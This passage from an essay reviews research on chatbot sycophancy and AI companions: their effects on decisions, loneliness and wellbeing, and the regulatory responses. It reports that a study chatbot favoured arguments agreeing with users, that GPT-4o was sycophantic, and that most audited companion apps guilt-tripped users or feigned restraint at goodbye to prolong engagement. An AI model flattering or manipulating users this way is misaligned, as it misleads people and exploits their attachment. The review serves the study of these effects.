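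Flattery may also do less damage than expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their first leanings and narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. The chatbot apparently gave people enough new information to outweigh the flattery.

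When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more flattering, people enjoyed it less and found it less useful. They also compared 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more flattery. A system that maximized users' enjoyment would therefore have a reason to limit its flattery. But these were single decisions in an experiment, and people may want something different from a chatbot they talk to every night.

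### Whether AI companions make people happier

Many people talk every night to AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner. These are probably the closest products on the market to a machine that supplies good company without other people. Most users know they are talking to a chatbot, so the happiness it brings them doesn't depend on the kind of deception that Nozick's experience machine requires.

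Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. Nature Human Behaviour has since published the study. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their favourite chatbot. The researchers measured wellbeing by averaging the answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

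People who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing. But at any given intensity, those who used them mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, with a regression coefficient of −0.48 (95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The association was also negative when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, or from the chat histories that 237 of them shared. On some measures it was stronger among people who used the chatbots heavily or shared more personal information with them. People with few close friends or relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but there was no sign that it made up for their lack of close relationships.

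None of this shows that companions make people unhappy. Suppose lonely people who rate their lives at 4 turn to a companion, which raises their rating to 4.5, while other users average 6. In a survey, companion users would score 1.5 points lower than other users, even though the companion had helped every one of them. Zhang and colleagues say they can't establish cause, because they questioned people only once and unhappiness may lead people to seek companionship. The headline of the university's announcement, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the data.

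Studies that follow people over time are a better guide to whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a twelve-month study in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using chatbots for company seemed to deepen loneliness later. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with other people. But something else, such as a divorce, could still cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

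Only randomized trials deal properly with that problem. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT by text or voice, on different kinds of topics, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants ended slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season. Those who chatted longest each day finished lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but they had chosen how long to chat, so this result is only a correlation, as in a survey.

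A larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested the effects of warmth itself. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to have a single conversation. People liked moderate friendliness best. After the first session, they rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

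By contrast, people were more attached to the friendly versions. They were about 6 points sadder to say goodbye to them, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting becoming separate from liking, a distinction Berridge draws in his work on rewards. Four weeks of daily conversation brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

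The extra pleasure of a friendly chatbot mostly wears off within a month, which makes it a weak substitute for soma. But the trial studied British adults in general, and a few minutes a day might do more for someone who has nobody else to talk to. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood warns users not to assume that what feels good now is good for them in the long run.

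Companion apps are also not necessarily very habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants chatted with the companion app Replika every day for 21 days, while others played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks after the trial. The same review describes an audit of six companion apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps tried to make them feel guilty, hinted at what they would miss, or even pretended to physically restrain them, and these tactics kept people engaged for longer. An app optimized to increase the time people spend on it would have a reason to use these tactics whether or not they made anyone happier.

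### Rules against dependence

When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test for sycophancy before launch, and it promised to add one. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if users liked the model in trials. This commitment departs slightly from treating users' approval as decisive, and it requires the company to judge what is good for people when their ratings suggest otherwise.

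China went further in July 2026, when it introduced rules against "emotional dependence" on chatbots, aimed especially at companions with humanlike personalities. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Dupré (2026) reports in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* that the rules ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to alert a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis. A happiness maximizer could support both measures, since a child may struggle to judge whether a companion is harming her, and alerting someone in a crisis may save a life.

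But one of the government's main motives is reportedly the falling birth rate. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said officials worried that chatbots would take people "out of the marriage market". The World State had no such worry because it grew its citizens in bottles. An official who followed Layard and De Neve's formula would give that motive no weight, since the formula doesn't count births. She would restrict adults' use of companion chatbots only if the chatbots made people less happy overall, and the trials so far have not shown that they do.
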